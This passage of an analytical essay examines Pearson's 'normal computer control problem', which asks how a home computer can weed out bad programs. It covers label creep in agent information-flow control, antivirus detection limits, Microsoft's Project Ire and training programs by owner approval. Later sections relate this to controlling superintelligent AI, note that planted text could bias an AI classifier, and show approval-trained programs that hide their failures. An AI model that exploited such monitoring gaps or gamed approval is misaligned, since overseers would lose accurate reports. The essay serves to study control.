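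The loss of usefulness comes largely from labels spreading. Once an agent has read one secret document, a cautious system has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as secret, because a language model mixes everything it has read into one stream of text. Other agents that read this output also acquire the label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this label creep in a simulator in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Some features of how the agents were connected correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of agents and how designers shared out tools also mattered. Better arrangements reduced the loss but could not fully prevent it, so the researchers concluded that such systems also need ways to remove labels.

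Removing a label is also a deliberate release, and somebody has to authorise it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may have good reason to release selected sensitive information, and that cautious rules can stop them from finishing tasks that require it. It discusses asking a person to approve each release, and recent work on planning tasks so that fewer approvals are needed. It also suggests replacing the plain "secret" label with an estimate of how much secret information each output contains, which would let a system treat a one-word summary differently from a full copy. The estimate would have to be accurate, because even a one-sentence output can leak an entire 256-bit key.

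Approval requests have the same weakness as Android's permission prompts, but they would at least show the owner a specific document and recipient instead of a general request to "allow access to files."

CaMeL's rules also apply only to what the agent does. When the agent hands the contract to the converter, the software enforcing the rules can treat this as a release and ask the owner for permission first. If she agrees because she wants a PDF, the converter can then upload the contract over its own connection. The operating system would still have to confine the converter to prevent this.

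## Telling bad programs from good ones

Sandboxes and data labels restrict good and bad programs alike, whereas antivirus software is supposed to single out the bad ones. When a commenter on *Defining the normal computer control problem* raised antivirus software, Pearson replied that most products seemed to rely on signatures rather than behaviour, and that they could not judge behaviour without some idea of what the user wanted. His description of the products was already out of date in 2017, but his point about behaviour has held up much better.

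### Signatures, reputation and behaviour

An antivirus signature, unlike a digital signature, is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string calculated from a file's entire contents. Changing a single character in the file changes its hash, so antivirus firms also look for stretches of code that many versions of the same malware share. Signatures rarely flag harmless programs, but somebody has to find and analyse the malware first.

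Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* illustrates how much this delay matters. In May 2026 a Microsoft team looked for relatives of a backdoor that the security company Acronis had described. They searched VirusTotal, a site that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products, and found a relative with a different hash, file names and install folder. One of 72 products flagged it on 28 May, and seven of 70 did a week later. The same products might do better on a customer's machine, where they can also watch the program run.

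A file's reputation is based on evidence such as how many computers have it, how long it has been around, where it came from and who signed it. A program that a million people have used for a year is probably safer than one that appeared this morning on three machines. Reputation can make new malware look suspicious before anyone has written a detection signature for it, but it can also make a new program from an honest developer look suspicious.

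With behaviour monitoring, antivirus software watches what a program does as it runs. A program that starts encrypting hundreds of documents a minute is probably ransomware, whatever its file looks like. Microsoft says the behaviour engine in its Defender product watches for more than 500 attack techniques. When it detects one, machine-learning models on Microsoft's servers analyse the activity and can stop an attack that has already started. TechDirectArchive's *What you need to know about Microsoft Defender Antivirus* (2025) adds that behaviour monitoring covers fileless malware, which may leave no file on the disk to match.

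Current products combine these methods, so Pearson's description does not fit them. G DATA's *Malware detection is hard* (2022) calls it a myth that antivirus products only match patterns and hashes, and says they have used other techniques for at least two decades. G DATA has an interest in saying so because it sells antivirus software, but Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit*, published in 2017, the same year as Pearson's comment, also describes layers of machine-learning models in Defender.

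He may still have been right about "most" detections. *Restricting Anti-Virus Won't Work* (2012) judged anomaly detection, which looks for unusual software, to be much less mature than signature matching. It quotes an antivirus company that searched its archive after the discovery of the Flame malware in 2012. The company had received samples of Flame through automated reports in 2010 and 2011, but its system had never flagged them for a closer look.

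### A program that contradicts its own verdict

Better products make fewer mistakes, but no product can eliminate them. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved this for viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, `D`. Given any program, `D` always finishes and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. An attacker writes a program, `CV`, that starts by running `D` on `CV` itself.
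3. If `D` returns "virus", `CV` infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and `D` is wrong.
4. If `D` returns "not a virus", `CV` infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and `D` is wrong again.

```
program CV
  if D(CV) = "not a virus"
  then infect another program
  else do nothing
end
```

No perfect detector can exist, because any detector `D` will misjudge the program `CV` built around it. Improving `D` does not help, since an attacker can build a new `CV` around the improved version. The proof holds even if no attacker ever writes such a program, because it only requires that one could exist.

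The converter does not copy itself into anything, so it is not a virus. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* explains why the result covers other behaviour too. Take any program `P`, make its own file changes harmless, and add an infection step at the end. The new program infects something only if `P` finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. The same reasoning works if the last step uploads a document instead. Rice's theorem extends it to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Some writers have used a related argument to claim that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

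### What the proof leaves possible

The proof rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is always right. Evans points out that a detector can still be right nearly all the time. It can also avoid one kind of error completely, although the extreme cases are useless. For example, a detector that calls every program a virus never misses one, but it flags every harmless program too.

A detector could also return "don't know" when it cannot classify a program. Nothing `CV` does next can make that answer wrong. A cautious owner could then refuse to run anything the detector had not cleared, but would lose the use of some harmless programs that were too complicated to analyse.

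Some questions are also easy to answer for limited classes of program. A program whose instructions never jump backwards always finishes, because it cannot repeat a step. A program written in a language with no way to request a network connection cannot make one by itself. A converter written in such a language would be easy to clear, but it could not check for updates.

Because real computers have finite memory, a checker could also, in theory, simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. This could take far too long to be practical, since even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

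Cohen thought that a suitable detector could catch any particular virus. One of his example viruses begins with the line `1234567`, so a computer can refuse to run any program that starts that way. The attacker can then change the line to `123456`, and the defender has to change the test. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving in response to each other. However, a later result by Chess and White, one of the two in 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), shows that for some viruses that rewrite themselves, no detector can catch every version without also flagging harmless programs.

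Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about behaviour monitoring. Cohen argued that it has the same limits as inspecting the file. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, and whether it does harm depends only on its input. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect. Cohen wanted to classify the program correctly, while Evans would let the detector intervene when the program acts. A monitor that blocked every attempt to modify another program would stop `CV` from infecting anything without having to classify it, but it would also stop compilers and software updates. Evans therefore thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without blocking useful behaviour, which is close to what Pearson said.

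### A hundred bad programs in a million

In everyday use, a detector's error rates matter more than programs like `CV`. If 100 programs in a million are bad, a detector that catches 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 bad programs and 9,999 good ones.

| | Bad programs | Good programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

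The detector raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (about 1%) are right, even though it could fairly be called "99% accurate." Overlooking how rare the bad cases are is known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same figures for a medical test and then applied the idea to computer break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers record a million events a day, including two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Write `I` for an event that belongs to an intrusion and `A` for an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is

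`P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]`

Here `P(I)` is 20 in a million. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit the usefulness of such systems. He doubted that the systems of the time could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

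In the example of the million programs, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one correct alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be correct.

These results depend on the assumed number of bad programs, and Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective. If 1% of the programs on a shady download site are bad, half of the original detector's alarms there are correct. This is a good reason to combine reputation with the other methods. An alarm about a file that appeared yesterday on an unknown site deserves more trust than the same alarm about a program that millions of people have used for years.

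### Removing programs without asking

Axelsson worried that frequent false alarms would lead a security officer to ignore all alarms. A controller that removes programs automatically has the opposite fault, because it acts on every alarm. In the example, it would delete 9,999 good programs to get rid of 99 bad ones.

Suppose each home computer has 100 programs, drawn from the same million. The controller would delete an average of one good program per computer, while only about one computer in 100 would have had a bad program. Most owners would be better off without the controller. Pearson's tolerance for minor misbehaviour that does not persist helps little, because a deleted program stays deleted until somebody puts it back. Mistakes would also affect many computers at once. If the detector is wrong about one version of a popular photo editor, it is wrong on every computer that has it,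 much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers together.

G DATA says antivirus products cannot tolerate false positives, and complains that people compare them unfairly with tools that can. A firm can avoid false alarms by flagging a program only when the evidence against it passes a high threshold, but then it misses more malware. Cohen noticed that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it, though this may at least slow the virus down.

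A controller can also make its mistakes less harmful. It could quarantine a program, which means moving it somewhere it can't run unless the owner restores it. If the program held a revocable capability for the network, the controller could withdraw just that, and the owner would lose only an update check if the alarm about the converter were false.

Another option is to ask a person before doing anything drastic. Microsoft does this in Project Perception, a set of AI security agents that entered public preview in August 2026. Some of the agents repair problems themselves, but they need a person's approval for high-impact actions, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense*. A company with a security team can work like this. At home, the owner would have to give the approval, and she can't check the alarm any better than she could check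 the program.

### Project Ire

A detector that understood programs as well as a human expert might raise far fewer false alarms. Experts reverse-engineer a suspicious file by working out from its machine instructions what each part does, but this is slow and there are too many files for them to examine. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, describes an AI agent that does this work by itself. The agent first identifies the type of file and maps the order in which its instructions can run. A language model then examines the program function by function, using tools such as decompilers, which turn machine instructions back into something like source code. The agent records the evidence for each finding, checks its claims against that record and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

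Microsoft reported two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files the system flags.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let an operating system control hardware. In the easier test, the malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Microsoft's Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware in the harder test. That test is more informative because none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify the files, and the files were all created after Ire's language models were trained.

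The precision figures are high partly because malware was common in both tests. Microsoft does not give the proportions, but the published rates imply that slightly over half of the files in each test were malicious. On the million programs, Ire would flag about 20,000 good ones at the driver test's error rate and 40,000 at the harder test's. At the higher rate, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be right. Microsoft does not propose to use Ire that way in its present form. On files that other tools could not classify, where malware is common, a precision of 0.89 could save the company's experts a lot of work.

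Malware classifiers are also hard to evaluate. Microsoft notes that no program can check whether a verdict is correct, so the standard is expert opinion. Microsoft's Mike Walker told Help Net Security that in several cases Project Ire had disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right.

There has been little new evidence since. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still listed the 2025 driver results and a plan to ship Ire within Defender under the name Binary Analyzer. Ire did correctly classify the LOTUSLITE variant that most products on VirusTotal had missed. But the team had picked that file because its behaviour matched known malware, so the case doesn't show how often Ire raises false alarms. The file also contained text naming a well-known hacking group, and Microsoft warns that such text could bias an AI's verdict. An attacker could presumably plant reassuring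 text to make malware seem harmless. All of these results come from Microsoft, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

### The converter and its honest twin

Many honest services convert documents on their own servers, so their programs have to upload each document. Suppose two companies distribute identical copies of such a program. One states on its download page that it converts documents on its servers, and its customers get what they asked for. The other promises that documents never leave the computer, so its customers have installed malware. A detector that examines only the program must give both copies the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them. This limit is separate from Cohen's theorem, since even a detector with unlimited time and a perfect understanding of the code would fail. The difference lies in what the companies told their customers.

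The standard methods would do badly here. No signature exists until someone discovers and reports the uploads. The converter's reputation improves as satisfied users install it, and its developers can sign it, as the makers of Crystal PDF did. A behaviour monitor could flag any program that reads a document and then sends data to the program's maker, but that rule would also catch online photo albums and backup services. It would even catch Defender, which Microsoft says sends unknown files, or information about them, to Microsoft's servers for analysis.

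Evans calls the question of which behaviour is malicious "highly subjective". His example is a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or a trade-off she knowingly accepted. To tell these apart, a detector needs information about the owner or about what the maker told her. It could, for instance, compare the converter's behaviour with the promises on its download page. That comparison would expose the second company, but not the developers who mentioned the uploads somewhere in several pages of terms.

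A system like Ire might be more useful to the owner if it described the converter without judging it. Its reports already explain what individual functions do, including one that fetched data from web addresses and was listed as a possible way to exfiltrate data. The converter's update check would need a similar function, so she would learn little from that finding alone. She needs a statement such as "This program sends every document you convert to its developers," and if the analysis ran during installation, she could read it before the first upload. But she would have to notice it, and the Android studies suggest that many people would click past it.

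## Training a computer to drop its bad programs

The home computer's owner cannot check the converter's instructions, but she can tell whether she likes the results of running it. Pearson wanted to base his control system on such judgements. In *Defining the normal computer control problem*, he asks readers to imagine removing malware from a computer "by training that system". In operant conditioning, an animal repeats actions that had good consequences and drops those that had bad ones, as when a horse learns to avoid an electric fence. Pearson thought nobody had applied this to a whole computer with arbitrary programs on it.

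Unlike a horse, which changes its behaviour after a shock, the converter keeps the same instructions however often its user complains. Feedback can change only how often the computer runs the converter and how much memory and network access the converter gets. The horse in Pearson's comparison therefore corresponds to the whole computer, and each program to one of the horse's habits. This kind of training would normally stop the uploads by removing the whole converter. To stop the uploads but keep the conversion, the computer would need to reward parts of the converter separately.

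### The older brain and the newer one

Pearson's main evidence that training could work was the brain. He linked to another LessWrong post from 2017, which claimed that the control problem had already been solved. The post compared the older parts of the human brain to people, and the newer cortex to a powerful AI. The cortex is much better at planning, but it still largely pursues goals that the older parts supply, such as food and company.

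One commenter on that post objected that evolution works slowly. A change to the brain takes many generations to spread, so rare failures have time to show up, while engineers often release a technology first and fix the rare failures later. This objection is serious if the analogy is meant to reassure people about superintelligence. It matters less for Pearson's problem, because that problem allows minor failures and a computer can try out a program and drop it within a week.

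The same commenter pointed out that the older brain did not design the newer one, and that there is no textbook "written down by monkeys" explaining how the arrangement works. This is a bigger problem for Pearson, because he needed a design he could copy.

Another commenter disputed the neuroscience, arguing that the older brain structures supply all of a person's motives, including the admirable ones. Someone may dislike doing homework but like the thought of being a person who does it, and both feelings would come from those structures. If so, the brain does not contain a simple system that restrains a smarter one, and it is poor evidence that such control is possible. It could still support Pearson's more modest idea that a reward system can steer something flexible without switching it off.

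### Thirty instructions per bit

A trained computer needs a way to turn feedback into decisions. In May 2017, Pearson argued in *Making decisions in a real computer* that such a computer should not try to weigh each action separately.

The usual theory of rational choice tells a decision-maker to pick the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Pearson imagined an AI doing this for a network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, using a processor that carries out 300 billion instructions a second:

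`300 billion ÷ 10 billion = 30 instructions per bit`

Thirty instructions might be enough to check that the next bit matches the file the computer is sending, but they are far too few to work out whether another file has become more important. Pearson considered having the AI choose 64 bits at a time, which allows 1,920 instructions per decision. But 64 bits can form 2^64 different strings, or about 18 billion billion, and the AI would have to calculate the expected utility of sending each one.

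This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because if two files are waiting, a sensible program compares those two options and ignores the other strings. Networks also send data in packets, often of up to 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits. At 30 instructions per bit, the AI could use 360,000 instructions to decide which file the next packet should come from. Pearson himself describes a similar arrangement, in which a simple program copies the bits and a slower one occasionally makes it switch files.

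Pearson's better example adds a video call that shares the connection with the file. Quality-of-service software can give the more urgent data priority, but he assumes that it needs more than 30 instructions per bit and so slows the connection down. It is worth running only when the call and the file compete for the connection. The system therefore has to decide whether to use the software, which Pearson describes as "a decision about how decisions are made". The same choice arises for memory, processor time and electrical power.

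Pearson called for more research on meta-decision theory, which concerns how to choose between ways of making decisions. He took the term from the philosopher William MacAskill, but he was interested in it because a decision procedure is itself a program that uses time and memory, and some procedures might never finish. Pearson wanted the system to predict which programs would be most useful in charge of each resource, give them control for a while, and let them choose the individual actions.

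A commenter objected that the two levels are not clearly separate. A program can treat "Will changing this line of code be good or bad?" as an ordinary question even if the line is part of the program itself, or it can create a successor that follows different rules. Pearson replied that a strong enough upper level would give control only to programs that respected its decisions, and that the objection assumed the lower level was better at prediction. He then conceded that the lower level probably was better at prediction in his own work on agoric computing. This weakens his reply, because an upper level that predicts badly can give control to a program it should have rejected.

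Pearson also left open where the programs that make decisions about control would come from, how often they should make them, and how.

### Auctioning the processor

Agoric computing shares out a computer's resources through a market in which programs bid for them. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed the idea in two papers from 1988. *Markets and Computation* makes the general case, and *Incentive Engineering* describes how programs could buy processor time and storage.

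Miller and Drexler mainly wanted large systems to use their resources well. Many operating systems let programs take turns on the processor, so a program can get more time by starting extra copies of itself. If three programs are running, each gets a third of the time, but if one of them starts seven more copies, it gets eight turns in every ten. In a market, every copy would have to pay for its turn.

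A simple auction would give each short slice of processor time to the highest bidder, but a program cannot raise its bid while it is waiting to run. If the price stays above its first offer, the program never runs and never gets a chance to offer more. Miller and Drexler compared this to trying "to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their solution was to let bids rise automatically:

`current bid = starting bid + rate of increase × time waited`

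In the auction house, bids rise at different speeds, like passengers on different escalators. A program chooses a starting bid, up to some maximum, and how fast the bid rises, and it gives the auction house access to an account. For each slice of processor time, the auction house finds the highest bid and charges that bidder the amount of the second-highest bid. This encourages programs to bid what the time is worth to them, because bidding less does not lower the price they pay if they win. If the winner's account cannot cover its own bid, the auction house passes it over and enters a fixed bid equal to whatever is left in the account.

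Suppose the photo editor always bids 6 credits, the browser always bids 4, and the converter's bid starts at 0 and rises by 1 each slice.

| Slices waited | Photo editor | Browser | Converter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | The editor runs and pays 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | The editor runs and pays 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | The converter runs and pays 6 |

The converter gets its turn even though its bid started at zero. The browser never runs because its bid is fixed below the editor's. A program that must run eventually should therefore use a moving escalator. If every program starts at zero on the fastest escalator, the auction becomes ordinary turn-taking.

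Owners of storage space charge each program rent at a rate set by auction, and evict programs that don't pay. A program can cover its rent by charging the people and programs that use it. One that is needed only occasionally can charge a retainer to the programs that depend on it. A forgotten program has no income, so it eventually disappears without anyone having to find it.

Such a market is secure only if programs cannot read one another's secrets, alter one another's code or take resources without paying. Miller and Drexler relied on capabilities to control access, so a market cannot replace the restrictions that capabilities provide. On an ordinary desktop, where the converter can do anything its user can do, it might rewrite the record of its own balance.

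### Broke after five sessions

Pearson's design added a person to the market. The user's feedback would determine which programs earned credits, so only the programs people liked would have enough credits to keep running.

Suppose each program starts with 10 credits. Running it for one session costs 2 credits, and the owner pays it 3 if she is satisfied and nothing if she is not. The converter satisfies her every time, while another program always annoys her with pop-up advertisements.

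| Sessions completed | Annoying program | Converter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 |

The annoying program has too few credits left for a sixth session. The owner never had to diagnose the fault, and the photo editor and browser ran as usual. This is subtle control in Pearson's weaker sense of weeding out bad programs, and it is automatic apart from the owner's reactions. The market can also stop some hidden programs, such as one that secretly uses the processor to make money for its authors. That program does nothing the owner would pay for, so it too runs out of credits, provided the system charges it for the time it uses.

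Occasional misbehaviour is harder to remove. If a program satisfies its user in a fraction `p` of sessions, its average gain per session is

`3p − 2`

This is positive whenever `p` is more than two-thirds. A photo editor that freezes in one session out of four gains an average of a quarter of a credit per session, so it will probably survive with its fault. Pearson did not want minor misbehaviour to persist, but at these prices it can persist if the program is useful enough the rest of the time. Lowering the payment would make the test stricter, but could bankrupt more programs the owner wants.

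The starting balance involves a similar trade-off. A balance of 10 credits lets every bad program run five times, while a balance of 2 would let it run only once and give it less chance to do harm. But a smaller balance also makes a good program more likely to be dropped through bad luck. Suppose a program satisfies its user in four sessions out of five, with the bad sessions falling at random. Its chance of eventually running out of credits is 50% if it starts with 2 and under 2% if it starts with 10.

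Five chances may be far too many. One commenter on Pearson's essay said that conditioning malware was problematic for the same reason that horses have trouble learning to avoid fences "with a few thousands volts applied to the wires". Real electric fences carry thousands of volts in pulses too short and weak to injure a horse, but the commenter evidently meant a lethal fence, which would kill a horse before it could learn. Similarly, malware that encrypts every file in its first session does its damage before the owner can withhold a payment.

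Pearson could reply that the definition of his problem covers only minor misbehaviour that should not persist, and that a sandbox or a backup can keep a program's first misbehaviour minor. For instance, capabilities could stop a new program from reaching more than one file. This is reasonable, but it means training would deal only with nuisance programs, and the most serious malware would be left to other methods.

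### Harm the owner does not see

The converter gains a credit every session because the owner likes its PDFs and does not know about the uploads. After 40 weeks and 80 documents, it has 90 credits, and the training has made it less likely to be dropped than many other programs on the computer. Her approval is only a stand-in for what she would want if she were better informed, and in this case she would want the converter dropped.

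Even after she learns the truth and stops giving the converter credits, its savings could keep it running for 45 more sessions if the system runs it for as long as it has enough credits. At two documents a week, that is more than five months. The same thing could happen with a program that was honest for years until its makers sold it to someone who added spyware, because the credits it had already earned would let it go on spying.

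The system could cap each balance at 10 credits, so no program could run more than five times after its income stopped. But a cap would hurt programs that people use rarely. If the system charged a credit a month for storage, a tax program that had 10 credits at the end of spring would be gone by the following winter, shortly before its owner needed it again. She could keep it by paying it a retainer, but she would have to remember to do so.

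Another remedy is to fine the converter by reclaiming the 3 credits the owner paid for each of the 80 sessions, or 240 credits in all. The converter has only 90, so the fine would bankrupt it at once. This would stop it effectively, but the developers would still have the documents. The fine also wouldn't act as a deterrent, because the converter has no wish to avoid bankruptcy. Its developers might want to avoid it, but they could release the same program under another name with a new starting balance.

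The most useful reply is to give the owner better information before she pays. With a tracker like TaintDroid, she could withhold payment from the first week. Miller (2017) treats rewards as one of several ways to get an agent, whether a person or a program, to do what somebody wants. Others include inspecting the agent beforehand, limiting its authority, explaining the request properly, and monitoring the effects. On the home computer, the tracker would monitor the effects, and payments would depend on what it found. But once a tracker has detected the upload, the system could just block it and let the converter keep running, which would suit the owner better than gradually driving out a program she finds useful by withholding payment.

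### Which program earned the credit

The owner often cannot tell which program to approve of or complain about. Suppose adware in the background slows the whole computer while she is editing photographs. She blames the photo editor and withholds its payment. The adware earns nothing either, so if each program has 10 credits, both go broke after five sessions. If the editor had saved 20 credits, it would outlast the adware and then recover. Savings would therefore protect the editor, although they also made the converter so hard to remove.

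Several programs may also contribute to one useful result. Displaying a PDF, for example, may depend on a separate font program that the owner never sees and would never think to pay. Machine learning researchers call the problem of working out how much each part contributed "credit assignment", and they have used markets to address it since the 1980s. In John Holland's "bucket brigade", simple rules bid for the right to act. Jürgen Schmidhuber later let the bidders set their own bids and required the system to conserve credit, so that programs could not create money by trading among themselves.

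Eric Baum built on this in the 1990s with a system he called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Small programs bid for control of a task. The winner pays its bid to the program that had control before it, acts, and then sells control to the next winner. When the task earns a reward, the program in control collects it. The system deletes programs that run out of money and makes altered copies of successful ones.

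On the home computer, the font program might pay 1 credit for control and prepare the fonts. The converter would then pay the font program 2 credits, make the PDF and collect 3 from the owner. Each program would gain 1 credit, even though the owner dealt only with the converter. If the fonts became unreadable, the owner would stop paying. A converter that kept buying them would then lose money, and the font program would eventually lose its customers.

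Baum tested the machine on a simulated problem in which programs move blocks between stacks to match a target, and reported that it learned to solve harder versions than earlier learning systems had. This is encouraging evidence that a market can divide credit among programs that each do part of a job. However, a computer can check exactly whether the blocks match the target, while the owner paying for a PDF has no such check. If she mistakenly approves a PDF and pays for it, the Hayek machine would still pass her payment back along the chain. It would even reward the program that helped the converter connect to its developers' server, if the converter needed that connection to finish the job.

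### Programs that are good at being liked

A market based on approval selects for programs that win approval, whether or not they work. Suppose two backup programs fail to copy a file. One displays an error, and the other reports success. A user who pays after each backup will probably pay the second program and may well withhold payment from the first. Over many sessions, she will train her computer to keep the program that hides its failures.

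Pearson suggested in his first essay that the programs in his system might avoid some of the problems of utility maximisers because nothing required them to maximise utility. This is partly right, since the backup program doesn't plan to deceive anyone. But a program can survive in the market without planning to, if its authors happened to write it in a way that pleases people. Authors who know how the market works can also design programs to survive in it. They could add a cheerful message after each task, or ask for payment as soon as the finished PDF appears, before anyone has opened it.

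The computer can prevent the crudest tricks. The operating system could draw the payment button itself, as it draws the camera button in user-driven access control. It could also wait a day before asking the owner whether she was satisfied, or ask about a few sessions chosen at random. Waiting would catch the backup that was missing a file, if she looked for the file within the day. None of these measures would help with the converter, because its PDFs would still be good a day later.

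Miller and Drexler imagined markets that used real currency and extended across many people's computers. In such a market, the converter's developers could sell the documents and add the proceeds to its account, letting it outbid an honest converter that relied on its users' payments. To prevent this, Pearson's system would need a closed currency that only the owner could issue. The same choice now arises for AI agents that trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such economies partly by how separate they are from the human economy, and expect the present course to lead to one with a highly permeable boundary.

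### Slowing down unfamiliar behaviour

The systems researchers have built that come closest to Pearson's trained computer do not use the owner's approval. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues took the immune system as their model. The body attacks many invaders it has never met by distinguishing its own cells from foreign ones, and they looked for a similar way for a computer to recognise its own normal activity.

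In 1996, Forrest and colleagues proposed a "sense of self" for programs on Unix systems. They recorded the short sequences of system calls, or requests to the operating system, that a program made during normal use, and then looked for sequences that were not in the record. If a program normally made the calls "open, read, write, close", the sequence "open, read, connect" would be unfamiliar. Their early experiments suggested that standard Unix programs had fairly stable patterns of calls in normal use, and that several known attacks on the email program sendmail and the printing program lpr produced unfamiliar sequences.

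Anil Somayaji and Forrest added an automatic response in 2000. Their system, pH, short for "process homeostasis", ran inside the Linux operating system and monitored every running program. When a program behaved unusually, pH delayed its system calls, and the delay grew exponentially with the number of recent anomalies. If, for example, the delay starts at a hundredth of a second and doubles with each anomaly, it reaches about ten seconds after ten doublings and nearly three hours after twenty. A program therefore hardly slows down after one anomaly but practically stops during an attack. Somayaji and Forrest reported that pH could stop intrusions before they compromised the machine.

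This comes closer to Pearson's definition than most security tools do. It works automatically, the other programs keep running, and a false alarm may lead only to a short pause rather than a deleted program. It could also have dealt with some harm that an owner never sees. If a previously harmless photo editor suddenly began sending its user's pictures to a new address, its calls might well look unfamiliar even though the owner was still happy with the program.

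The method would probably miss the converter, which has uploaded every document since the first day, so the uploads are part of its normal pattern. Learning that pattern on a clean machine doesn't help, because no clean version of the converter exists. The method also treats any change as suspicious, so a program might run slowly after a legitimate update until the system had learned its new behavior. The converter does well on both approval and normality, which are different stand-ins for what the owner wants.

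### Why computers did not become marketplaces

Miller and Drexler asked in 1988 why nobody had built an agoric system if the idea was so good. They answered that programmers had not yet needed one, because better programming methods let small teams manage ever larger programs. They also admitted that accounting and negotiation add too much overhead in small systems. For example, a two-microsecond auction triples the time needed for a one-microsecond word lookup. They expected markets to become worthwhile as computers and networks grew.

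Computers and networks did grow enormously, but programs on a home computer still do not bid for the processor. One LessWrong member later suggested that markets often give programs the wrong incentives. A program that holds the only copy of a useful table is a monopolist, so if it tries to maximise its profit, it will charge too much. Other programs will then waste memory on their own copies. A programmer could avoid this by merging the table with the programs that use it, but the merged program might be a monopolist too, and repeated merging would leave very little of the market.

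Others in that discussion thought security was the obstacle, since software that handles money has to be much safer than most existing software. They also pointed out that programs written for the same owner already cooperate, and that programmers' time costs far more than the computing time a market would save. The last explanation seems particularly strong for a home computer, which is idle for much of the day. Central planning has also improved. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables.

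Markets for computing did develop outside the computer. Cloud companies rent out processing and storage by the second, but people or their employers pay, rather than the programs. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposed a market for programs that move between machines and buy resources wherever they arrive. The word "agoric" is still used in the name of a company that, according to *next gig agoric*, makes tools for programming smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

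Most of these reasons concern efficiency, so they do not count strongly against Pearson's version. He wanted a market to control programs, and an owner might accept a slower computer if the market got rid of malware. The market could also charge programs by the session, as in the converter example, to avoid the overhead of auctioning every slice of processor time.

Pearson kept working on the design after his 2017 essays and planned a book about autonomy to go with it. His outline compares the administrator of an ordinary computer, who installs good programs and removes bad ones, to a dictator in a command economy. He wanted to replace this administrator with a market that a person would train, and to let programs try out new programs on the machine. The outline describes what the architecture would do "if realized". No one seems to have published a test of it on a computer running real malware,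 so there is no measurement of how many bad programs the training would remove or how many good ones would go broke.

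## Would solving it help to control advanced AI?

Pearson hoped his work would help people control a superintelligence as well as keep malware off their laptops. In *Defining the normal computer control problem*, he claims only that the ordinary problem is more tractable than research on superintelligence and might produce useful insights. He doesn't claim that it matters more, because he thinks nobody could know that until afterwards.

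His reasons are spread over the essay and its comments, but they amount to an argument with four steps:

1. An ordinary computer is easier to control than a superintelligence.
2. People can study the ordinary problem by experiment.
3. The two problems have a similar structure.
4. Solutions to the ordinary problem, or the ways in which they fail, will therefore teach people something about controlling AI.

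The conclusion is modest because it counts failures as helpful too. One benefit Pearson lists is that people could show exactly where a method goes wrong when they apply it to a superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on its third step. Solving an easier problem may not help with a harder one, even if the easier problem allows endless experiment. Draughts, for example, is easier than medicine and allows such experiment, but we don't expect it to teach us how to treat a fever.

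Pearson cared a good deal about the second step. In another discussion, he said he would give more attention to theoretical papers on AI safety if they proposed experiments that could prove them wrong. A commenter on the essay liked his approach for a related reason. The commenter preferred to build up present knowledge of safety and control rather than assume that every future AI will follow one decision theory.

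### Pearson's own doubts

Pearson listed two drawbacks. Working on the problem might speed up AI by giving researchers a common platform, although he did not consider the control system itself an AI, since it would have no set of problems to solve. The work might also distract people from superintelligence. Neither seems to have happened, mainly because so few people took up the problem. He also counted possible help with intelligence augmentation (using technology to make people more capable) as a benefit that some readers would see as a drawback.

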